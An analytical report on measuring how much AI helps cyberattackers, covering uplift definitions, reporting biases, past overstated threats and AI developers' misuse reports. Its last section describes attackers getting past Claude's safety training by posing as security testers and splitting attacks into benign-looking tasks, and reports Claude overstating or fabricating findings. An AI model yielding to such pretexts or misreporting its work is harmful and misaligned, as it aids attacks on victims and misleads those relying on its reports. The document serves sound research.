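# Estimating how much AI helps attackers from unreliable incident reports

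## What misuse uplift is and how an attack becomes a report

Misuse uplift is the difference between what attackers achieve with artificial intelligence (AI) and what they would have achieved without it. The attackers are criminals and state hackers who break into computers or defraud their users. The AI is mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Attackers use these models to write phishing messages (emails or texts that trick someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file), find vulnerabilities (software flaws that let an outsider in) and write malware (malicious software). In this report, an attack is AI-enabled if the attacker used AI for at least one step.

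Nearly everything the public knows about such attacks comes from incident reports, meaning any published account by an AI developer, a security company, a victim, a government, a journalist or the criminals themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed this material for the second *International AI Safety Report*, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored hackers use AI in their operations, but could not tell whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

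### Adoption, capability and uplift

Estimating how much AI helped attackers requires knowing which attacks would have happened and succeeded without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual baseline. For example, a gang that uses a chatbot to draft a ransom note in one minute would probably have written it by hand in twenty, and the victim would have been no better off.

Because the baseline is invisible, people tend to use a number they can get, such as the share of attacks in which AI played a part. An October 2026 CBS News headline, for example, reads *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. That share could reach 100% without a single extra victim. Growth figures have the same problem. The security company CrowdStrike reported 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think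 tank CSIS, says this figure needs context because most of those attacks used existing methods. The same analysis describes LAMEHUG, malware built by the Russian hacking group Fancy Bear. Although LAMEHUG uses a language model to scout the victim's system and collect intelligence, CrowdStrike's analysts saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication.

Test results are the other common substitute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, produced working exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) in 72.4% of its attempts during testing. But Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, and CSIS judged that the gap between laboratory results and what attackers deploy was significant at the time. Even a model that attackers can use may still help them little, because an attack is a chain of steps. If attackers already succeed at one step 95% of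 the time, a model that excels at that step can improve their results by about 5% at most. This is one reason *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calls capability assessments an imperfect proxy for risk. An uplift study comes closer because it compares people who attempt a task with AI against a baseline, such as people with only the internet.

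### More attacks, better attacks, bigger victims

Murray and colleagues, a team led from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, distinguish three kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is the growth in the number of attacks:

volume uplift = (attackers with AI × attempts per attacker with AI) ÷ (attackers at baseline × attempts per attacker at baseline)

Suppose 100 gangs would each attempt ten attacks a year without AI, while 120 gangs would each attempt fifteen with it. Attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,800, a volume uplift of 1.8. The formula does not distinguish newcomers whom AI drew into crime from existing gangs that now work faster.

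Efficacy uplift is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the chance at baseline. If 5% of the gangs' attempts would have succeeded and 6% now do, efficacy uplift is 1.2. Volume uplift and efficacy uplift multiply, so 50 successful attacks a year become 108. Multiplying the number of successful attacks by the average damage per success gives the expected yearly loss, which Murray and colleagues set out to model.

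Target uplift means that attackers who used to target small victims can go after larger, richer and perhaps better-defended ones. It has no simple equation, so Murray and colleagues model matched pairs of attacks, such as ransomware against a small firm and against a large one by gangs of the same ability. They look at how AI changes the number of attackers and of successful attacks in each. A plain count of attacks would miss target uplift, because the total stays the same if attackers hit ten hospitals instead of ten corner shops.

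An error in the baseline carries over into all of these results. Murray and colleagues define their baseline as a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest test task in their model. They filled it in largely with statistics from the previous two or three years, before attackers widely used AI, and had experts review the values. This is sensible, but they acknowledge that crime also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. The Cl0p gang, for instance, used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, and now increasingly just steals them. Figures from 2023 may therefore differ from the correct baseline for 2026, which is what 2026 would have looked like without AI.

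The right baseline also depends on who is asking. A government that wants to know how AI as a whole has affected crime needs to compare against a world without AI. A developer about to release a new model needs to know how much it adds to what attackers can already do with existing models, and that uplift may be much smaller.

### One attack, from the school network to the database

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. Many gangs also copy the files out first (exfiltration) and threaten to publish them. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group supplies the encrypting program and affiliates carry out the break-ins. In September 2026 an affiliate of 3AM, one such group, broke into the network of a group of British schools.

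*3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compro* (Coker, 2026) describes the sequence of the attack. The first recorded activity was on 10 September, when the intruder took stored passwords from the backup system. Over the following days, the intruder created two backdoor accounts (hidden ways back in) with administrator rights and stole 40 financial files. On 19 September, the intruder linked three separate domains, which are directories of accounts and computers, so that an account in one would work in the others. This gave the intruder access to 50 machines, and they encrypted 37 of them.

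An attack can become public only if someone notices it. Ransomware is easy to notice because the attackers demand payment. *Ransomware victims spot attacks only after data theft* (Tarre, 2026) summarises a survey by the security company ExtraHop, in which 14% of ransomware victims learned of the attack only when the demand arrived. A spy who copies files and leaves sends no demand, so the theft may go unnoticed. Official figures miss unnoticed attacks too. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* covers only what organisations can identify and recall, and warns that it may underestimate the total.

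Someone then has to investigate. Victims can hire an incident response firm, a company that investigates and ends intrusions, but only 16% of businesses in the UK survey said they use or would use one from the government's approved list. Security companies also have telemetry, the records their products automatically collect from protected computers. They use such traces to extract indicators of compromise, technical details such as a file fingerprint or a server address that others can use to check whether the same attacker reached them. The security company Bitdefender investigated the school attack, but its researchers never established how the intruder first got in.

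That investigation produced the AI label. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Bitdefender's own account, Baciu separates attacks in which a model writes the malware, attacks in which human engineers build the tools with AI's help, and attacks in which AI runs the intrusion itself, choosing commands and reading the results. Baciu placed the school attack between these categories, as a hybrid of human and AI operation. Much of the evidence for AI involvement is timing. On 13 September the attacker retried a task nine times, each time 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, whether the change was tiny or a complete rewrite. A person would probably have needed longer for the rewrite. Other signs included a call to the backup software that did not match its documentation, the kind of mistake a model makes when it writes from memory. But the researchers had no access to the attacker's machine,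 so they could not tell which model was used or whether a person was pasting text back and forth.

An investigator with less complete logs might well have reported this as ordinary ransomware. Victims are even less able to tell whether AI was used. In interviews for the UK survey, most organisations were not explicitly aware of AI in the attacks on them, though they assumed that attackers were using it. Even a correct report of AI use doesn't establish whether it gave the attackers any uplift. Bitdefender assessed that nothing in the hybrid approach needed skill or spending beyond what these attackers already had. AI may have saved them some hours of tedious work, but it is unknown whether the schools would have escaped the attack if the attackers had not used it.

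Bitdefender published on 3 November, 45 days after the encryption. Most attacks never become public reports. Of the UK businesses that identified a breach, only 40% told anyone outside the organisation about the most disruptive one, and that includes private disclosures, such as telling a bank. The UK government estimates that about 9,000 businesses suffered a ransomware crime in a year. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses fear stigma of ransomware*, 323 organisations reported one to the police-run Report Fraud service between April 2025 and March 2026, or roughly one for every 28 in the survey estimate. The 9,000 figure is uncertain because it scales up the answers of perhaps fifteen firms, but it would have to be far too high to account for the whole difference.

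The trade press reported Bitdefender's account the next day. Coker kept the word "hybrid" and included the timing evidence. Woollacott (2026) also used the word in the headline, *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, but the article's summary line referred to "AI-automated attacks", a stronger claim than Bitdefender's. A case can pass from coverage like this into a collection such as the AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which then counts it as one more incident on a chart.

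### The reporting equation

A short equation captures what happens along the way:

expected reports = N × d × r × p + F

Here N is the true number of AI-enabled attacks in some period, d is the chance that someone detects such an attack, r is the chance that whoever detects it also recognises the use of AI, and p is the chance that an account then reaches the public. The reporting rate is the product of d, r and p. F is the number of false reports, mostly attacks without AI that someone labelled as AI-enabled.

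If there are 1,000 AI-enabled attacks, and d is 50%, r 20% and p 10%, ten true reports are published. Five false reports bring the total to 15. If security companies then teach their analysts to look for retry timings like those in the school attack, and r doubles to 40%, the total becomes 25. That is a rise of two-thirds, though the attackers have done nothing new. Better monitoring (a higher d) or a surge of public interest in AI (a higher p) would also raise the total without any change in the attacks. Conversely, if attacks double while victims become half as willing to talk, the total stays the same.

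F, the number of false reports, can be large because it grows with the number of attacks made without AI. Suppose the example also included 20,000 such attacks, with the same chances of detection and publication, and investigators wrongly saw AI in 1% of those they examined. This would add ten false reports, as many as the true reports in the first year.

The terms can also change as attackers change their methods. CSIS points out that AI can erase the language and coding habits that analysts use to recognise a particular group. Text and code that look like everyone else's may also make the use of AI harder to detect, which would lower r just as use spreads. Counting reports is also unreliable because one attack can produce several. The school case had three accounts within two days, so a count of articles would treat it as three events.

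Even a perfect estimate of N would not measure uplift. If every ransomware gang adopted AI tomorrow but kept attacking the same victims with the same success, N would rise to the total number of attacks while uplift would be zero.

### Who can see what

AI developers have their own telemetry in users' conversations with their models. They can see an attacker ask for malware, sometimes before there is a victim, but they seldom learn whether the attack worked. They also lose sight of attackers who switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Bengio and colleagues note that use of these models can move entirely offline, outside any oversight.

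Security vendors and incident response firms examine the victim's machines. They can time an intruder's commands to the second, as Bitdefender did, and still know nothing about any AI model the intruder used. Companies like these produce most threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods.

Victims know what they lost, but they usually know little about how the attack was carried out. In the survey behind Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report*, 65% of ransomware victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. That is a claim about uplift, but the victims had not seen the same attack carried out without AI, so they had nothing to compare it with.

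Governments and police mostly collect what victims tell them. The FBI's complaint centre first counted complaints involving AI in its report for 2025, and PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* gives the total as 22,364. The centre counted only complaints that mentioned AI, so the total includes people who guessed that AI was involved and misses people who never suspected that the voice they heard was cloned. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the FBI thinks the number could be too low.

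Criminals are best placed to know whether AI helped them, but they also have the most reason to lie about it, especially if they sell AI tools. They are more candid in private. In leaked conversations, members of the ransomware group Black Basta routinely discussed using ChatGPT to draft phishing messages. Journalists and database editors mostly depend on what others choose to release.

Failed attacks are missing from nearly all of this evidence. Murray and colleagues observe that attackers reveal little, and usually only their successes, while victims can disclose only the attacks they detect, and often don't disclose those. Efficacy uplift is a ratio of success rates, which can't be calculated without data on failures.

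The evidence that attackers have adopted AI comes mainly from incident reporting and threat intelligence, which Bengio and colleagues caution "rarely allow for confident attribution" of a trend to AI. The number of recorded attacks could rise because of AI assistance, better detection or some unrelated cause. Bengio and colleagues also found that most evidence on crimes that use AI-generated content, such as voice-clone fraud, comes from incident databases, with little systematic measurement.

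Their judgments about 2024 and 2025 varied by trend, though. They thought AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people), because models can clearly do this work and several sources describe attackers using them for it. They thought AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably secondary to other factors, but allowed that some of the attackers were unlikely to have launched their attacks without it.

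## How cyber threats were overstated, and sometimes understated, before generative AI

Security companies, officials and journalists got cyber threats wrong long before attackers had chatbots. The older cases are useful because people have had time to investigate them and can often show where a false number or story came from.

### A virus, a trillion dollars, a water pump and some toothbrushes

Michelangelo was a virus that spread on infected disks and would destroy a computer's data on 6 March 1992, the artist's birthday. Before that date, John McAfee, the founder of an antivirus company, told reporters that it threatened between 50,000 and 5 million computers. In *The Little Virus That Didn't*, Smith describes how two news agencies spread the 5 million figure around the world, while many articles barely mentioned or omitted McAfee's antivirus business. The estimate came from a study that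 found the virus on 15% of the computers at 600 sites. Projecting that rate to the whole world is valid only if those sites were typical. Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a security consulting group, had told reporters to expect 10,000 infections at most.

After 6 March, reporters could trace only a few thousand machines affected by Michelangelo. That count included 2,400 at a New Jersey college, where only 400 computers turned out to have any virus, and few of those had Michelangelo. McAfee later estimated 10,000 by counting calls from victims and guessing that one victim in twenty had called, which implies about 500 calls.

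The company that McAfee had founded produced a much larger number in January 2009, when it announced during the World Economic Forum in Davos that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion to data theft and cybercrime in the previous year. It based the figure on a survey of about 1,000 executives, whose companies had lost intellectual property worth an average of $4.6 million. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), who investigated the figure for the news organisation ProPublica, learned that McAfee technology, marketing and sales staff had multiplied the average loss by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. For that method to produce $1 trillion, each company in the survey has to represent roughly 200 companies.

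The trillion-dollar figure appeared in McAfee's press release but not in the report it announced. Jackie Rees Ulmer, one of the Purdue University researchers who had analysed the survey, saw a draft of the release a few days beforehand and raised concerns. McAfee's spokesman said that nobody at Purdue had told the company the data could not support the number. Four months after the release, President Obama used the figure in a speech, and a government review published that day cited the press release as its source. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, had trusted the figure because of Purdue's involvement, and largely stopped using it after making inquiries. A later study, also paid for by McAfee, produced an estimate about a third as large, according to International Business Times' *Global Cost Of Hacking Exaggerated*. Morgan (2020) still defended the original figure in *McAfee Vastly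 Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime*, calling it "on the money".

General Keith Alexander, then director of the US National Security Agency, was still citing the trillion-dollar figure in 2012. In the same speech, he said that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year, and credited the security company Symantec. But Symantec had only repeated the figure, with a footnote to a legal paper that did not contain it. One of the researchers behind Symantec's report told Maass and Rajagopalan that the footnote should have named a different paper, which cited a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said the number was not its own and pointed to a Justice Department document that credited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a paper from the US Chamber of Commerce, which credited the FBI. Anyone who saw the figure in several of these places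 could have mistaken them for independent sources.

False reports of individual attacks can start from real evidence. In late 2011 a pump failed at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the control system's logs and found that someone had used a contractor's account to connect from a Russian internet address five months earlier. On 10 November a state intelligence centre reported that a cyber intrusion had burned out the pump. Joe Weiss, a control-system security expert, first published some of the details on his blog, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs*. The press soon described the incident as possibly the first successful cyberattack on American infrastructure.

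ICS-CERT, the US government team for incidents in industrial control systems, sent people to inspect the site, interview staff and collect logs. Its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on 23 November, found no evidence of an intrusion. The contractor, Jim Mimlitz, explained the log entry to the Associated Press (2011) a week later. The water district had phoned him in June to ask for help with some data, and he had logged in while on a family holiday in Russia. The state's investigators had inferred a stolen password and sabotage from this login without calling Mimlitz, whose name was on the account.

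The toothbrush attack seems never to have happened. According to SecurityWeek's *Were 3 Million Toothbrushes Really Used for a DDoS Attack?*, the story began on 30 January 2024, when the Swiss newspaper Aargauer Zeitung reported that criminals had infected 3 million internet-connected toothbrushes and used them to flood a Swiss company's website with traffic. The attack supposedly took the site down for four hours and cost millions. The rest of the newspaper's article mostly cited general research by the security company Fortinet. A week later, the website Tom's Hardware covered the story in English and it went viral.

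Fortinet then said that the toothbrushes had only been an example of a type of attack, and blamed translation for the confusion (404 Media, *The Viral Smart Toothbrush Botnet Story Is Not Real*). An update to Tom's Hardware's *Security firm now says toothbrush DDOS attack didn't happen* (2024) reports that the newspaper disagreed. The newspaper said Fortinet's Swiss representatives had described a real attack, including its duration and the scale of the damage, and had raised no objection when they saw the text before publication. It is unclear who is right. In either case, the newspaper had checked the story only with Fortinet, so the check could not reveal a mistake Fortinet had made itself.

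### How one answer adds $10 billion

Most estimates of cybercrime losses in these years, including McAfee's trillion-dollar figure, came from surveys. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research argued, mostly with arithmetic, that such estimates deserve no trust.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people what they lost to online crime, in a country with 200 million adults. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people. If one of them claims to have lost $50,000, the national estimate rises by

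$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

even if the other 999 lost nothing.

When some survey respondents exaggerate their losses and others forget theirs, the errors don't roughly cancel, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit on how much they can overstate one. Suppose a survey finds 20 victims who each lost $500, for a true total of $10,000. If one of them adds two zeros by mistake and reports $50,000, the total will be five times too high even if the other 19 claim to have lost nothing.

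If real losses were all about the same size, an analyst could simply delete the odd answer. But losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases make up much of the total, so a claim of $50,000 may well be true. Florêncio and Herley describe this with the Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities such as wealth. In their version, the share W of the total that belongs to the top fraction P of people is

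W = P^((α − 2) ÷ (α − 1))

where α is a number above 2, and values closer to 2 mean more concentration. For American household wealth α is about 2.32, which gives the richest 1% about a third of the total. If cybercrime losses are equally concentrated and 2% of the 1,000 respondents are victims, there are 20 victims and each is 5% of the group. The formula gives the top 5% about 48% of all losses. So nearly half of the national estimate comes from one person, whose answer nobody has checked.

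Actual losses look even more concentrated than that. In a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, the mean loss was $857 and the median (the middle value) was $200, a gap that corresponds to 59% of losses falling on the top 1% of victims. The problem remains when researchers read payments from a public ledger instead of surveying people. *Averages don't characterise the heavy tails of ransoms*, which analyses more than 5.4 million payments to bitcoin addresses found in malware or ransom notes, warns that an average depends heavily on whether it includes the few largest payments.

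Heavy tails can push an estimate down as well as up. Most small surveys will miss the largest losses and come out too low, while the occasional survey that catches one will come out far too high. Estimates can therefore vary widely from survey to survey even when respondents answer honestly. The US Federal Trade Commission's estimate of the cost of identity theft fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. For the 2006 estimate, the commission surveyed nearly 5,000 people and excluded two answers that did not look like identity theft. Including them would have added $37.3 billion and more than tripled the estimate.

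A larger survey reduces random sampling error, but not the error from people who make things up. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% are habitual liars, up to half of the reported victims may have made up their reports. Victims may also be more likely to respond. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 people are victims, and half of the victims respond but only a tenth of everyone else does. The survey then has 100 victims among 1,080 responses, or about 9%, when the true rate is 2%.

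Florêncio and Herley recommend discarding any loss estimate that lacks a median or some other measure of concentration. Their argument is strongest for sums of money. On a yes-or-no question, one false answer among 1,000 changes the result by only a tenth of a percentage point. Respondents still need to know the answer, though, which is a problem for the 2026 survey in which 84% of ransomware victims reported that attackers used AI.

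They also overstate their case a little when they say that the bias is always upward. That is true of careless or dishonest answers from people who know what they lost. But a company that never notices the theft of its designs reports no loss, and if enough companies are in that position, the estimate could be too low despite a few wild exaggerations.

### Adding up the costs, crime by crime

In February 2011, a report by the defence contractor Detica for the British government put the yearly cost of cybercrime to the UK at £27 billion, about 1.8% of GDP. It attributed £21 billion of this to companies losing business secrets or suffering espionage, a figure that experts and the press widely disbelieved. The chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence asked a group of academics to set out what people knew, what they could reasonably estimate and what they could only guess.

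*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) collected the best available figure for each crime and separated criminals' revenue from three other categories. Direct losses are what victims suffer, including the time they spend repairing the damage. Indirect losses fall on society more widely, for example when people stop trusting online banking. Defence costs range from antivirus software to police work. The total cost to society includes these three categories but not criminals' revenue.

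"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" separated old crimes that had moved online from crimes the internet had created. Tax and welfare fraud cost the typical citizen a few hundred pounds a year. Payment card fraud, an older crime transformed by the internet, cost somewhere between a few pounds and a few tens of pounds. New crimes such as fake antivirus software cost only tens of pence. A report that counts tax fraud as cybercrime because people now file their taxes online can therefore report a very large total even if none of the fraud involved hacking.

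Defending against the new crimes cost much more than the criminals earned from them. In 2010 one botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent about a third of the world's spam. It earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on keeping spam out.

Anderson and colleagues refused to add up their figures because some were solid, others were extremely rough, and they expected that people would quote a total without the caveats. They calculated many of their global figures by multiplying British ones by twenty, since the UK has about 5% of the world economy, and they claimed only to have the orders of magnitude right.

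Even simple counts could be badly wrong. When Dutch police took down the Bredolab botnet, it was said to have infected 30 million computers, but the evidence suggested about 3 million. The count was too high because internet providers keep reassigning addresses, so the same computer can appear under many of them. Inflated counts of phishing sites and attackers also led some police forces to think the problem was too large and scattered to tackle, when a small number of gangs were behind many of the incidents.

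Seven years later, Anderson, Barton and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found much the same costs per citizen. But by then surveys of crime victims had established that about half of all property crime took place online, so crime really was moving online even though the inflated totals had been wrong about the cost.

### Were data breaches growing?

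Heavy tails also affect growth figures. Symantec reported that the number of data breaches rose by 62% from 2012 to 2013 and the number of exposed records by 493%. The figure for records included a breach initially reported at 200 million records and later revised to 3.1 million. With the correction, the rise was still 282%. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) tested whether jumps like these meant that the problem was getting worse.

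The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian nonprofit, kept a public list of American breaches that included 2,253 with a record count from 2005 to September 2015. The smallest and largest of these were eight orders of magnitude apart, so one huge breach could outweigh all the others in its year. The sizes roughly followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve and a few cases are far larger than the rest.

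Edwards and colleagues then fitted models in which the typical size of a breach, or the number of breaches per day, could change over time. They penalised each extra parameter, so they would choose a model with a trend only if the trend explained more than noise. The best models had no trend for either malicious breaches or accidents such as lost laptops. Breaches of 500,000 records or more showed no trend either. The largest breach in the data, the theft of 130 million card numbers from the payment company Heartland, happened in 2009.

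To see how much yearly totals could vary by chance, researchers simulated 10,000 sets of them from a model in which the underlying risk never changed. The number of exposed records jumped by 282% in 17.6% of the year-to-year changes. A rise large enough to look like a crisis would therefore occur about once every six years with no change in the underlying risk.

They report that a 62% rise in the number of breaches was nearly as common, at 14%, but this is harder to accept because one giant case affects a count of breaches much less than a total of records. The daily rates in their model imply about 200 breaches a year, and chance should seldom move that number by more than a quarter. Heavy tails are a convincing explanation for wild swings in records or losses, but a weaker one for a large rise in the number of incidents.

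The list also contained only breaches that had become public, so a change in reporting could have hidden a trend. The models could also have missed a sudden recent change. In the last year of the data, hackers took 80 million records from the health insurer Anthem and 37 million from the dating site Ashley Madison. Only about 1% of the simulations had two breaches of that size in the same year. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the number of breaches may have stayed flat because attackers and defenders improved at the same pace, in which case breaches would have fallen if attackers had not improved. Measured against that counterfactual baseline, new tools can help attackers a great deal in a decade when the number of breaches stays the same.

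### Do false alarms discredit new warnings?

By 2012, American officials were warning almost routinely of a "digital Pearl Harbor". In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), the communication scholar Sean Lawson compared such "cyber-doom" scenarios, in which a cyberattack brings a whole society to a halt, with research on blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of cities. People in those events seldom panicked, and societies proved more resilient than planners had feared. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins likened the warnings to the American government's case for invading Iraq in 2003. They argued that officials were again asking the public to accept a grave threat on evidence it could not check, while a growing industry stood to profit from the response.

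The usual reply is that a warning can prevent the harm it predicts. After Michelangelo, antivirus vendors and some reporters insisted that the coverage had saved thousands of people from losing data. This is quite plausible, since anyone who read the headlines could scan for the virus or leave the computer off on the day it was set to trigger. But this argument also makes a warning hard to refute, because low damage is consistent with both a false alarm and a warning that worked.

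The size of the gap helps to tell them apart. McAfee estimated afterwards that the virus struck 10,000 computers. If 5 million had carried it, people must have protected 99.8% of the infected machines in time, which is very hard to believe of the general public in 1992. If 50,000 had carried it, they would have needed to protect 80%, which is at least conceivable. So the reply may hold for the bottom of McAfee's range, but not for the 5 million that made the news.

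Brito and Watkins's complaint about secret evidence is stronger than an argument from past failures, because famous false alarms don't show how often warnings are false. People retell the toothbrush story because it was wrong and funny, but they rarely retell routine warnings that proved right, and no one has kept a complete list of both. The cases are more useful for showing where errors arise. Michelangelo was a real virus, companies do lose trade secrets, the contractor did connect from Russia, and criminals do hijack household devices. The mistakes came when someone extrapolated from a small sample, mistook a log entry for the cause of a failure, or reported a possible attack as an actual one. These mistakes are a better reason to doubt a large total or a claimed cause in new reports about AI than to doubt that attackers use AI at all.

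Experts have also underestimated threats such as ransomware. In November 2016 McAfee Labs (2016), the research arm of the antivirus company, predicted that ransomware attacks would peak in the middle of 2017 and then decrease in both volume and effectiveness, according to Fierce Electronics' *McAfee Labs Threats Predictions Report Previews Cyber Threats for 2017 and Beyond*. McAfee expected free decryption tools, new anti-ransomware technology and continued police action to weaken the gangs, according to IT World Canada's *Ransomware down, IoT threats up in 2017 predicts McAfee*. Liska (2017) disagreed in *7 Ransomware Trends to Watch for in 2017*, arguing that criminals would keep using ransomware as long as it was profitable.

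Ransomware was still a small business at the time. UC San Diego's *Google Estimates $25 Million in Ransomware Payouts* (2017) describes a study that traced about $25 million in payments over two years. Chainalysis, a company that took part in the study, later counted more than $1 billion in 2023 alone. The two figures do not cover exactly the same gangs, but that is unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap.

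McAfee overstated losses from cybercrime in 2009 and underestimated the future threat from ransomware in 2016. Both mistakes suited a company that sells security software, since the first made the threat look enormous and the second assumed that the industry's products would work. A source's commercial interest is a reason to check its numbers, but we can't tell from it whether they are too high or too low.

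## What AI developers report about misuse of their own models

An AI developer has users' conversations with its models and some details about each account, such as the network address it is used from. If an attacker only asks for advice, that is all the developer has. If the model works as an agent, running commands itself and reading the results, then passwords, file listings and stolen documents from the victim's network also pass through the developer's systems.

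Account details can mislead, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used the company's model, Claude, against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month using stolen API keys, codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that the traffic looked like it came from legitimate customers.

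OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. In one case, a Chinese law enforcement official asked ChatGPT to help plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Weeks later, prompts from the same account indicated that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with another model's help, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics*. Without those prompts, OpenAI's records would have shown only a successful refusal.

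Accounts that no filter or investigator flags never enter the record at all, and a developer can't count what it has missed.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known developer report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it described as Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it and banning the accounts, and published the report in November.

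The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. To get past Claude's safety training, the attackers claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were running defensive tests. Claude then scanned the target, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take.

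The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some coverage did not distinguish the organisations targeted from those breached. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, an otherwise careful article, began by reporting that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

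Anthropic counted the failures in this case, which few incident reports do. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one target in six, but nobody knows how it would have done against the same targets without Claude.

The most widely repeated figure was Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. Anthropic based this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At peak times the framework made several requests per second, faster than anyone could type. Anthropic did not publish a formula, but it gave two examples of how the work was divided. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People account for between 1% and 14% of the time in these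 examples, while Anthropic put the human share of total effort at 10 to 20%. Anthropic must have counted something besides these hours, or averaged in phases where people did more.

The percentage also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. He called the campaign the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but not fully automatic.

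Klein also estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. This is closer to a measure of uplift than the percentage is, because it compares the campaign with one run without AI. However, it only estimates the labour saved. A state intelligence service can probably find ten hackers for a campaign it cares about, so the same organisations might have lost the same data without AI. But a criminal working alone might not have been able to carry out the attack without that saving.

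Anthropic disclosed that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These false claims also make attack logs less reliable as evidence, because the logs partly consist of the model's own account of how well the attack went. A developer reading them could count an invented success as a real one. Anthropic wrote that it had validated the intrusions it counted, but did not describe how.

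The published report gave no reasons for blaming China. Klein later gave CyberScoop several, including overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, and a list of targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had further evidence he could not share. The working hours are weak evidence, since they fit many office workers in the region and are easy to fake. The overlaps in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but outsiders haven't seen them.

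Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose developer was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Later cases make the choice look less strange, since attackers seem willing to use a good model even when its developer may be watching. The official who used ChatGPT worked in Chinese law enforcement, and in 2026 Anthropic described another spying operation in which Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, used Claude.

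### The critics, and what later evidence answered

Many security researchers reacted to the GTG-1002 report with irritation. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. A specialist who goes by djnn, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, said such reports normally include details such as web domains, file fingerprints and the names of the attackers' tools. Anthropic had published none of these. The Stack contrasted Anthropic with the security company Volexity, which a month earlier had published technical indicators for a group it believed was using language models.

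Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with the company. There are good reasons to withhold the conversations, which only the developer has, because they may contain a victim's stolen data or show other attackers which prompts work. Those reasons apply less to server addresses, which other companies routinely publish without naming a victim. Sharing indicators only in private also leaves the public relying on people who signed agreements with Anthropic, none of whom can easily disagree in public.

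Anthropic had already acknowledged that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs for testing security, and wrote that the novelty lay in how Claude connected them. The use of familiar tools makes it harder to judge how much AI helped the attackers, since ordinary scripts can also scan thirty networks at once. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up and which would have gone as well with standard tools.

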